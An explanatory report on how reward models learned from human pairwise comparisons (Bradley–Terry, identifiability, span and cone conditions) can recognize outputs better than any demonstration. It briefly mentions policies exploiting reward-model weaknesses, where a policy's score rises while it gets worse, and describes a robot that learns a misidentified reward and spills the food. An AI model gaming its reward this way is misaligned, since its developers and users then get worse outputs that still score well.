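# Which human comparisons teach a reward model to recognize outputs better than any demonstration

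## Demonstrations, comparisons and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, such as an answer, a summary or a poem. Developers usually train it on human judgments. People choose the better of two outputs for the same request, and training adjusts the reward model until the chosen outputs tend to score higher. Developers then use the scores to train the system that writes the outputs, known as the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way and released in 2022.

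During training, a policy can start to produce outputs better than any example its developers had to show it. The reward model must score those outputs correctly, even though its own training data may contain nothing as good. Choosing which pairs of outputs people should compare to make this possible is a problem in experimental design, and statisticians were working on paired comparisons long before language models existed.

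Some tasks need no human comparison, because a proof checker or a test can grade the result. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two of NVIDIA's language models, describes a training environment that compiles each C++ program the model writes, runs it against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. This report concerns work that only judgment can grade. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives an example in which two chatbots each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and no fact can settle which poem is better.

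### Demonstrations and imitation

A demonstration is an output that someone supplies as an example of how to do a task, such as a written answer, a recorded chess game or a human driver's steering. The simplest way to use demonstrations is to imitate them, and the simplest form of imitation is behavior cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated action as probable as possible in each situation the data cover. Language models get much of their training this way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that pre-training on large amounts of text and later fine-tuning on example answers both consist of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of an existing text.

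That objective does not measure the quality of an answer. A policy that copies a mediocre answer perfectly scores as well as one that copies an excellent answer perfectly. The objective even penalizes a policy for putting probability on a better answer that nobody demonstrated, because that leaves less probability for the demonstrations.

Errors also build up over long tasks. Suppose a policy errs at a rate ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered, and a task has T steps. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic result that the expected number of mistakes can grow with T²ε, because one mistake leads to situations the demonstrator never encountered, where further mistakes are more likely. The growth falls to Tε if the demonstrator can also label the situations the policy reaches. Even then, the policy only gets closer to matching the demonstrator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023),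 a study of the safety of predictive AI systems, argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond the ability of the people it imitates.

A model trained on demonstrations can sometimes outperform every demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimated how skilled each demonstrator was in each kind of situation and filtered out the weaker behavior. The resulting policy could outperform even the best demonstrator. These gains are easiest to understand as the result of pooling demonstrations. When players blunder in different places, the good moves of some can correct the mistakes of others, and a policy that combines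 each demonstrator's best behavior may beat all of them. Pooling doesn't help when all the demonstrators share the same limitation. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), most people value imitation because it trains quickly and can stand in for an expert who is slow or absent, not because it might beat the expert.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

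Telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than producing a good one. Lambert calls it far easier, for both humans and AI models, and Sun and van der Schaar give the same reason for preferring comparisons to demonstrations at scale. Someone who could not have written the better of two legal memos may still be able to pick it out, and their choice carries information even if both memos contain errors.

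Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each output $i$ has a hidden quality, its reward $r_i$, and that a judge prefers output $i$ to output $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the better output leads by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and the worse output still takes more than a quarter of the votes. With no lead the choice is a coin toss; with a lead of 3 the better output wins about 95% of the time. Only differences appear in the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. Reward on this scale has no natural zero.

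The model is an approximation, and Lambert lists several ways people depart from it. Their preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). Preferences can also drift as a labeler works through a long batch, or be swayed by how the options appear on screen.

The idea dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that each stimulus produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that a judge picks the stimulus whose impression is stronger at the time. Ernst Zermelo published the formula above in 1929 to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952 while analyzing taste tests of pork from pigs on different diets. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) briefly outlines the formula's history.

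Lambert traces this line of work in AI back to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one. The main reference is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had people choose between stretches of play by agents in Atari games, fitted a reward model to the choices and trained the agents on its scores. Laboratories began applying the method to language models in 2019. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

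### Fitting and using a reward model

The standard recipe starts from a language model and adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number. For each human judgment, the reward model scores both outputs. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ under which the recorded choices are most probable, assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds. This comes to the same thing as minimizing, on average over all the judgments,

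$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_c$ the output the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. When the chosen output scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. When it scores 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the parameters is nearly three times as strong. Most developers pass through the data only once, according to Lambert, to avoid overfitting.

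The simplest use of the finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the top-scoring answers. In full reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and optimizing too hard for its score can make the policy worse while the score rises.

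By late 2026, this kind of training is used alongside automatic grading. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded answers as a standard part of training, and the Nemotron 3.5 pipeline sends each sample to a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. Several recent systems use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before it scores and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites findings that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. Lambert reports that they tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. These findings can both be true, because a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers while a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

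Training recipes also differ in what the reward model compares. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it judges every pair of responses the policy samples for a prompt. Nemotron 3.5's chat training compares each response with one fixed response from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf reward model that scores each response on its own, and its developers collected no new human labels.

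In all these cases, a machine does the judging. Human comparisons are used earlier, to train the reward model, and a gap in them affects every policy later trained on its scores. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, votes from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. It says NVIDIA responded with a bigger reward model and more training data, but deciding how much data to add doesn't settle which comparisons to include.

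### Two answers to one question

Suppose a town council asks whether to close its main street to cars, and two advisers write answers, A and B. To work with the answers mathematically, we need to represent each one as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Here the vector has three entries: how many relevant considerations the answer covers, how many of its claims it backs with evidence, and its length in hundreds of words. A's vector is (4, 2, 5) and B's is (3, 1, 4).

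In the basic theory, reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = w\cdot\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the feature vector and $w$ the weights. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 1, −0.5), so that readers like coverage, like evidence more, and dislike length. Then A has a reward of 1.5 and B has a reward of 0.5, and judges will prefer A about 73% of the time. The experimenter sees only the votes and must infer the weights from them.

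The votes depend on the difference vector, the features of A minus those of B, which is (1, 1, 1). The Bradley–Terry probability is $\sigma$ of the dot product of the weights and this vector. Comparing A with B therefore gives information about only one combination of the weights, in this case their sum.

In a real reward model, the features are the numbers in the language model's last internal layer, often thousands of them, without names like "evidence". Sun and van der Schaar describe the same linear model on top of such representations. The linear model is exact when the representation stays frozen. If training also changes earlier layers, the features change along with the weights and the linear theory becomes an approximation.

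The policy now writes a third answer, C, with features (5, 4, 5) and a true reward of 4. The two advisers' answers are the demonstrations, and A is the best demonstration, meaning the one with the highest true reward. We want to know C's reward minus A's, which we call the target contrast. Its difference vector is (1, 2, 0) and its true value is 2.5.

A design specifies which pairs to compare and how often. Kahle and colleagues define it as a set of non-negative weights that add up to one, where each weight is a pair's share of the judgments. Three answers, A, B and C, make three possible pairs. With 1,000 judgments, one design assigns them all to A against B, and another assigns 500 to A against C and 500 to B against C. The compared pairs need not include the target contrast. A design works if we can estimate that contrast precisely from the votes it collects.

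### What "better than demonstrated" can mean

A fourth answer, D, also comes from the policy and has features (7, 4, 5) and a true reward of 5. "Better than the best demonstration" can now refer to three different achievements.

The policy has to *produce* the better output, meaning one with a higher true reward than A, as it did with C and D. A policy can do this without a reward model, as the chess imitator did. A reward model cannot make it happen by selection alone, because best-of-N sampling only picks from the N outputs the policy has already produced.

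The reward model has to *recognize* a better output. It succeeds if it scores an output above A exactly when that output's true reward is higher than A's.

*Ranking* better outputs means putting C and D themselves in the right order, although both lie above everything anyone demonstrated.

A reward model can recognize outputs better than any demonstration without being able to rank them. Suppose training only on votes between A and B produced the weights (−0.5, 2, −0.5), which penalize broader coverage.

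| Answer | Source | Features | True reward | Score under the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | demonstration | (3, 1, 4) | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A | best demonstration | (4, 2, 5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | policy | (5, 4, 5) | 4 | 3 |
| D | policy | (7, 4, 5) | 5 | 2 |

The wrong weights and the true ones both score A exactly 1 above B, so both predict that A wins 73% of the votes, and more votes between A and B would not reveal the error. The wrong weights also correctly score C and D above A, but they wrongly score C above D. With best-of-N sampling, the council would get the worse of the two new answers, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to leave considerations out.

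The reward model has to recognize outputs that are better than A and rank them. Ranking matters more as training goes on, because once most of the policy's outputs are better than A, knowing that an output beats A no longer helps to choose among them.

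## When a set of comparisons determines which output is better

In the town council example, the wrong weights and the true weights made the same prediction about A and B, so more votes between those two answers could not show which weights were true. Statisticians say that the weights are not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited comparisons of the chosen pairs would determine its value. One can show that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two reward functions that predict the same choice frequencies on every compared pair but disagree about the quantity.

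Comparisons can settle the question we care about without identifying the whole reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by treating a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function $R$ into data, and the intended use as a function $g$ that turns $R$ into an answer. The data suffice if $f(R)=f(R')$ always implies $g(R)=g(R')$, so that all reward functions that fit the data give the same answer. A reward model can therefore have the wrong weights as long as it gets the target contrasts right.

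Votes between A and B fail even this easier test, because they do not determine whether C is better than the best demonstration. The weights (−3, 1, 3) fit the votes, since they also put A exactly 1 above B, but they put C 1 below A.

### What comparisons cannot fix

People usually compare answers to the same prompt. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that such comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This does no harm in best-of-N sampling, where all the candidates answer one prompt. It matters if a developer uses the scores to find prompts the policy handles badly, because an answer that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another. Comparing answers to different prompts would determine how the constants differ, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking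 Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

The unit of reward comes from an assumption too. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes how noisy judgments are, so a reward difference of 1 always corresponds to the same choice probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each output has its own unknown noise level. In that model, doubling all the rewards and noise levels leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the unit. To resolve this, the paper adds information about single outputs, namely the probability that an output's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

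The most important gap arises when the two outputs in every compared pair have the same value of some feature. That feature's entry in every difference vector is then zero, so the votes carry no information about its weight. This can happen because the feature is missing from all the outputs or present in all of them to the same degree. If every answer people see is equally polite, for example, their choices do not show how much they value politeness, and a policy may stop being polite without lowering its score. A milder problem arises when features always vary together, as all three do between A and B, because the votes then do not determine their separate weights.

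### Outputs without shared features

Suppose each output has its own reward, like a chess player's strength, rather than one computed from features. We can draw each output as a point and join two points if people compared those outputs. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the drawing falls into separate pieces, no number of votes on the same pairs can rank an output in one piece against an output in another. With votes only on A against B and on C against D, we could add 100 to the rewards of both C and D without changing the predictions for either pair.

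One link is enough to join two pieces. If people also compare B with C, we can add up the differences along the chain:

$$r_D-r_A=(r_D-r_C)+(r_C-r_B)+(r_B-r_A).$$

Rankings of whole chatbots meet this requirement easily. Sun, Shen and Ton cite a public ranking with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which the average model took part in over 26,000. In preference data for reward models, each output typically appears in only one comparison, so N outputs yield N/2 pairs, and no pair is connected to another. If outputs shared no features, we could learn only the order within each pair from such a dataset. A reward model can therefore learn about new outputs only through features that different outputs share. Sports analysts likewise rate a team before its first match from facts such as who plays for it. Sun, Shen and Ton trace the linear version of this method to a 1973 paper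 by Springall.

### When one output always wins

Identifiability concerns unlimited votes. With a limited number, maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way of fitting rewards to votes, can fail even if the comparisons link all the outputs. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 showed that, once we fix the additive constant, the estimates are finite and unique exactly when every split of the outputs into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each vote. We must be able to follow arrows from any output to any other.

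Suppose output C has won all ten of its votes against output A. If C's lead over A is $d$, the probability of those ten wins is $\sigma(d)^{10}$, which is about 0.28 for a lead of 2, 0.94 for a lead of 5 and 0.9995 for a lead of 10. The probability keeps rising as the lead grows, so no finite lead fits best, and a fitting program will report whatever lead it had reached when it stopped.

Now suppose D also wins all ten of its votes against A, and there are no votes between C and D. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, classify such cases by tracing chains of wins. If chains run both ways between two outputs, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only one way, the fitted probability is 1. If no chain runs either way, they call the probability "arbitrary", because every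 value fits the data equally well. C and D fall into this last case, so the data don't show which of them is better, even though both beat the best demonstration every time.

This is likely to happen with outputs that are much better than the demonstrations. The true leads of C and D over A are 2.5 and 3.5, so they should win about 92% and 97% of their votes against A. With ten votes each, there is about a one in three chance that both win all ten. With enough votes, both would lose some, which would reveal their order, but the further ahead of A they are, the more votes this takes.

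Reward models with shared features have the same problem. If some set of weights scores every winner above the loser, scaling those weights up always reduces the training loss. Such weights always exist when the difference vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and each pair has a single vote. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze datasets in which an infallible judge picks the best of several outputs and the rejected output comes from the same batch. The better output then wins every comparison, and the fitted reward differences grow without bound unless something limits the reward model. In practice, developers stop training early or penalize large weights, so the size of a learned reward difference partly reflects the training settings.

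### Two conditions for a new output

Let $v_1,\dots,v_m$ be the difference vectors of the compared pairs and $w$ the true weights. Let $t$ be the difference vector of the target contrast, which is the new output's features minus those of the best demonstration. We want to know exactly when comparisons of other outputs determine $w\cdot t$.

With unlimited votes we learn the exact frequency $p_k$ with which the first output of pair $k$ wins. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the reward difference of that pair:

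$$w\cdot v_k=\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

If $t$ is a weighted sum of the compared vectors, $t=a_1v_1+\dots+a_mv_m$, then $w\cdot t$ is the same weighted sum of the known reward differences. The weights can be negative. The set of all such $t$ is called the span of the compared vectors.

If $t$ lies outside the span, there is a vector $u$ that is orthogonal to every $v_k$ but not to $t$. Adding any multiple $c$ of $u$ to the weights leaves every predicted frequency unchanged but shifts the target contrast by $c\,(u\cdot t)$, so the contrast can take any value. The size of the target contrast is therefore identifiable exactly when $t$ lies in the span of the compared difference vectors. We call this the span condition.

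*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) requires the same condition for a related problem, in which an experimenter measures one set of items to find the best item in another. In one of its examples, a bartender serves a customer affordable whiskies to work out which expensive one to recommend.

To see the condition at work, suppose the council also has two weak drafts. E has features (3, 0, 4) and F has features (2, 0, 2), so E covers one more consideration and is 200 words longer. Their true rewards are −0.5 and 0, below both demonstrations. People compare A with B and E with F, and never see C. The vectors are (1, 1, 1) for A minus B and (1, 0, 2) for E minus F, and C minus A is

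$$(1,2,0)=2\,(1,1,1)-(1,0,2).$$

A wins 73% of its votes against B, which gives a reward difference of 1. E wins 38% of its votes against F, which gives −0.5. C's lead over A must therefore be 2 × 1 − (−0.5) = 2.5, which is correct. The same votes don't determine whether D is better than C, because no combination of A minus B and E minus F produces D minus C, which is (2, 0, 0).

The second condition applies if we know only which output of each pair is better, not by how much. Each difference vector $v_k$ is the preferred output minus the other, so $w\cdot v_k>0$ for every pair. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes each such preference as cutting the space of possible weights in half. If $t$ is a linear combination of these vectors with nonnegative coefficients, at least one of them positive, then $w\cdot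 t>0$ and the new output is better.

The converse follows from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If no such non-negative combination produces $t$, then some vector $u$ satisfies $u\cdot v_k\ge 0$ for every pair and $u\cdot t<0$. Adding a tiny positive multiple of the true weights to $u$ makes every $u\cdot v_k$ strictly positive and keeps $u\cdot t$ negative. The resulting weights agree with every recorded preference but rank the new output below the best demonstration. So order alone proves the new output better exactly when $t$ lies in the cone formed by all non-negative combinations of the preferred difference vectors. We can call this the cone condition. Order proves the new output worse exactly when $-t$ lies in the cone.

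C also passes this test. The judgment that A is better than B has vector (1, 1, 1), and the judgment that F is better than E has vector (−1, 0, −2). Twice the first vector plus the second is (1, 2, 0), which is the vector for C over A. Anyone who accepts those two judgments and the linear model must therefore accept that C is better than A.

### Correctness against brevity

For example, outputs might be described by two features, the number of correct claims and brevity, measured in hundreds of words saved. Judges compare two answers of equal length and prefer the one with an extra correct claim. They then compare two answers with the same number of correct claims and prefer the one that is 100 words shorter. The preferred difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cone contains every output that is at least as good as the best demonstration on both features and better on at least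 one.

A new output with two more correct claims and 100 fewer words has the contrast (2, 1). The judges' rankings alone determine that it is better. Another new output, with three more correct claims but 200 more words, has the contrast (3, −2). Neither this vector nor its negative lies in the cone, so the rankings don't determine whether this output is better or worse. The judges have shown that they prefer correctness and brevity, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

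Vote shares can show how much correctness counts relative to brevity. If the more correct answer wins 73% of the votes and the shorter one 62%, the weight on correctness is 1 and the weight on brevity is 0.5. The long output then leads by 3 − 1 = 2 and should win 88% of votes against the best demonstration. If the shorter answer had instead won 88% of the votes, the weight on brevity would be 2 and the long output would trail by 1, even though the majority preferences would be the same.

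A different pair could also help. Suppose judges prefer an answer with one more correct claim even though it is 100 words longer. This adds (1, −1) to the preferred vectors. The long output's contrast is 2 × (1, −1) + (1, 0), so the order of the judges' preferences is now enough to determine that the long output is better. If the judges prefer the shorter answer, the comparisons still don't determine which output is better, and the experimenter has to try a different trade-off between correct claims and length.

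Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy judges can reveal more than perfect ones when comparing stretches of an agent's behavior. A perfect judge always picks the better option, however small the gap, while a Bradley–Terry judge errs more often when the options are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited votes. When a dataset has only one vote per pair, how often judges would prefer each option has to be estimated by pooling pairs with similar features.

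A frequency can also have more than one explanation. If 62% of people choose the shorter answer, everyone may mildly prefer brevity, or a 62% majority may insist on it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of judges, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more outputs. Suppose half the judges rank three outputs X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, just as if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would show the difference, because Y never comes first.

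Order data, which show which output is better but not by how much, become a problem when a system has to balance gains on some requests against losses on others. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a language model as a stock of strategies learned in pre-training, and later training as learning which strategy to use for which request. The model cannot tell all requests apart, so it sometimes has to use one strategy for a mixed group. A strategy that is slightly better on two requests and disastrous on a third wins two comparisons out of three, so order data would favor it. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any such model and any training method, there are goals on which even noiseless, unlimited order data lead to a result worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies.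 They report that an impossibility result also holds for noisy choices under a version of the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, so noise doesn't always provide the information about preference strength that a policy needs. Picking the best of several answers to a single request doesn't raise this problem, because it requires only their order.

### A merit that no demonstration has

The hardest case for learning from demonstrations is an output that is good in a way no demonstration is. Suppose a new answer, G, matches A on coverage, evidence and length, but also proposes closing the street for one month, counting the shoppers and then deciding. We add a fourth feature, which is 1 if an answer proposes a trial like this and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for every demonstration.

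G minus A is (0, 0, 0, 1). Every difference vector between demonstrations ends in 0, and so does every combination of them. The span condition therefore fails, and so does the cone condition, because the cone is part of the span. A trial could be worth +5 or −5, and either value would fit all the votes perfectly. No number of further comparisons among the demonstrations would settle whether G is better than A, and neither would adding more demonstrations that propose no trial.

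The unknown weight of a trial also affects outputs whose other merits we can measure. If C had proposed a trial too, its lead of 2.5 over A would no longer prove it better, because the trial might lower its score by more than 2.5. But if we are confident, for reasons other than the votes, that a trial changes the score by at most 1, then C with a trial still leads by at least 1.5.

A trained reward model still gives G a score, and in the linear case we can trace where it comes from. The gradient of the training loss for each vote is a multiple of that pair's difference vector, so plain gradient descent never changes the weight on trials. The proposal therefore adds nothing to G's score if that weight starts at zero, and adds or subtracts a random amount if it starts at a random value. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that learn a reward in one environment and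 act in another. If the two environments let the agent reach very different situations, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to choose one function over others that fit the data equally well.

The experimenter can close the gap by showing judges pairs of answers that differ in the missing feature, even if neither answer is good. For example, comparing B plus a proposal for a trial with B alone gives the difference vector (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the missing direction.

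### Features learned before the comparisons

One objection is that a neural reward model starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, not from a list in which trials have their own entry. The language model's internal features may already relate a proposed trial to things on which the demonstrations do differ, such as checking a claim or admitting doubt. Suppose the model represents a trial as half a relevant consideration plus one claim backed by evidence. Then G minus A is (0.5, 1, 0), which is half the difference between C and A. The votes on A against B and E against F now give G a lead of 1.25.

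This partly solves the problem, since a reward model relies on shared features to score any new output. But *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes from the classical theory that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) turns this idea into a number, called connectivity, that applies to neural networks as well as linear models. For any two reward functions the model could represent, the paper divides how much they disagree about the compared pairs by how much they disagree about the outputs on which the model will be tested. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If two functions agree on every compared pair but disagree about the test outputs, connectivity is zero and the test ranking is not identifiable.

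They also measured a version of connectivity on real data. They fitted linear reward models to fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. The test labels came from another reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test (×10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Test accuracy |
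|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two more safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which is consistent with its higher connectivity. Connectivity doesn't explain everything, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but slightly beats HH-RLHF. The test also used ordinary answers, not ones chosen to be better than everything in the training data.

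Even with shared features, the votes contain no direct evidence about trials. The lead of 1.25 depends on how the language model happened to represent a trial, and no judge checked it. If readers see a trial as a way to avoid the decision, its true value is negative, and no vote between demonstrations will correct the score. A different language model might represent trials differently and produce another score from the same votes.

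Reward models trained on the same comparisons can prefer different outputs if they start from different language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma language models on identical preference data with identical settings. They had the models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love". On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, it mostly disappeared, but a gap between models based on Qwen and the other two remained. More data can therefore help, probably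 because larger datasets contain more pairs that bear on the difference.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models from different pre-training runs disagreed more. Agreement on familiar pairs is therefore weak evidence that the human comparisons determine the scores of unfamiliar outputs.

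Even reward models with the same features can disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten small scoring layers trained on the same preference data on top of one Gemma model. Their scores for the same answer varied widely, and constant offsets could not explain the variation. Some of the variation may come from differences in scale or from incomplete training, so it doesn't prove that the data failed to determine the ranking.

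Finally, shared features don't help if the representation leaves out what people care about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested this with a simulated robot that feeds a person. When the reward model's input included everything the preferences depended on, the trained robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the input left out the food, success fell to 4%. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The preferences reflected what happened to the food, but the reward model attributed them to things that were in its input, including the angle of one of the robot's joints.

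## Learning to rank strong outputs from comparisons of weak ones

In the council example, two judgments about four mediocre answers were enough to prove that C beats the best demonstration. The general argument for training a reward model on weak outputs is that people can usually tell which of two is better, and the better one tends to have more of some features and less of others. Many judgments together therefore give a direction in which quality rises. Outputs better than any demonstration lie further in that direction, so a reward model that has learned this direction will score them higher and rank them correctly.

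Each step can fail. Judges make mistakes, although random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs. The weak outputs may not differ in the feature that matters, as when no demonstration proposes a trial. The winners may share a feature that did not make them win. For example, if good answers in the data also happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length. Quality may also stop rising as a rewarded feature increases. In the council example, each further consideration adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, but a real reader would probably not finish an answer with forty of them.

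### How accurate the learned reward has to be

The theory goes back to Brown and colleagues, who gave a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator. In their setting, an agent collects a reward in each state it passes through. The return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. The true reward of a state $s$ is $w\cdot\varphi(s)+\epsilon(s)$, where $w\cdot\varphi(s)$ is the learned reward and $\epsilon(s)$ is its error.

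Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the true return of the best possible policy and $J(D)$ the average true return of the demonstrations. The learned policy beats that average if

$$J(\pi^*)-J(D) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\max_s|\epsilon(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best policy's. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy is from the best policy in the features it collects, with the weights scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The last term bounds the return lost to errors in the learned reward. In the worst case, that reward undervalues the best policy at every step and overvalues the learned policy by as much, which explains the factor of 2. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up these errors over the discounted steps.

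With an error of 0.01 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01, or 2 units of return. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. A demonstrator who reaches 97 therefore leaves enough room for improvement, but one who reaches 99 doesn't, even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero.

A written answer can count as a single step, so there is nothing to add up across steps. If every score is within 0.5 of the true reward, the top-scoring answer is at most 1 worse than the best answer available. We can therefore be sure that the reward model's choice beats the best demonstration only if the policy produces an answer more than 1 better than that demonstration.

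The maximum in the formula covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached, and comparisons of weak outputs give the least information about those states. We know from the theorem how accurate the learned reward has to be, but not whether any set of comparisons will make it that accurate.

### Volume and precision

Brown and colleagues then ask how much a ranking reduces reward ambiguity, which they define as the volume of the set of weight vectors, of length at most 1, that fit what we know. Suppose an expert can take action a, b or c and always takes a. We learn that a is best, but b might be nearly as good or disastrous. From a ranking of all three, we also learn what to do if a becomes unavailable. A full ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the others, plus the comparisons among the others, so it leaves no more ambiguity than knowing only the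 best policy.

This is true but doesn't help much with weak outputs, because the ranking in the proof covers all policies, including the best one. A ranking of weak outputs contains no information about the best policy, so it may leave more ambiguity than a single optimal demonstration would.

Brown and colleagues also prove a corollary that $\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$ random comparisons are enough to remove $x$ percent of the ambiguity, assuming that each comparison rules out half of the wrong weights that remain. Removing 99% would take seven comparisons. They concede that nobody can sample such comparisons at random in practice.

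We can check the halving with geometry. If a comparison's difference vector points in a random direction, a weight vector at an angle of θ degrees to the true one predicts the wrong winner with probability θ/180. In a space with many dimensions, almost every weight vector is nearly at right angles to the true one, so this probability is close to one half and halving is about right at first. But a weight vector only 18 degrees off predicts the right winner in nine comparisons out of ten, and one 1.8 degrees off does so in 99 out of 100. A random comparison therefore rules out a smaller share of the remaining weight vectors as they get closer to the true one.

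Volume is also a poor measure of precision. Halving the width of a region in each of $d$ directions divides its volume by $2^d$, so halving the width in every direction takes about $d$ halvings of the volume. Removing 99% of the volume shrinks the average width to about 22% of its original value with three features, but only to 99.9% with 4,096, the number in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Seven comparisons can therefore remove nearly all the volume and leave us almost as uncertain as before about any particular pair of outputs.

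### Early tests in games and simulated robots

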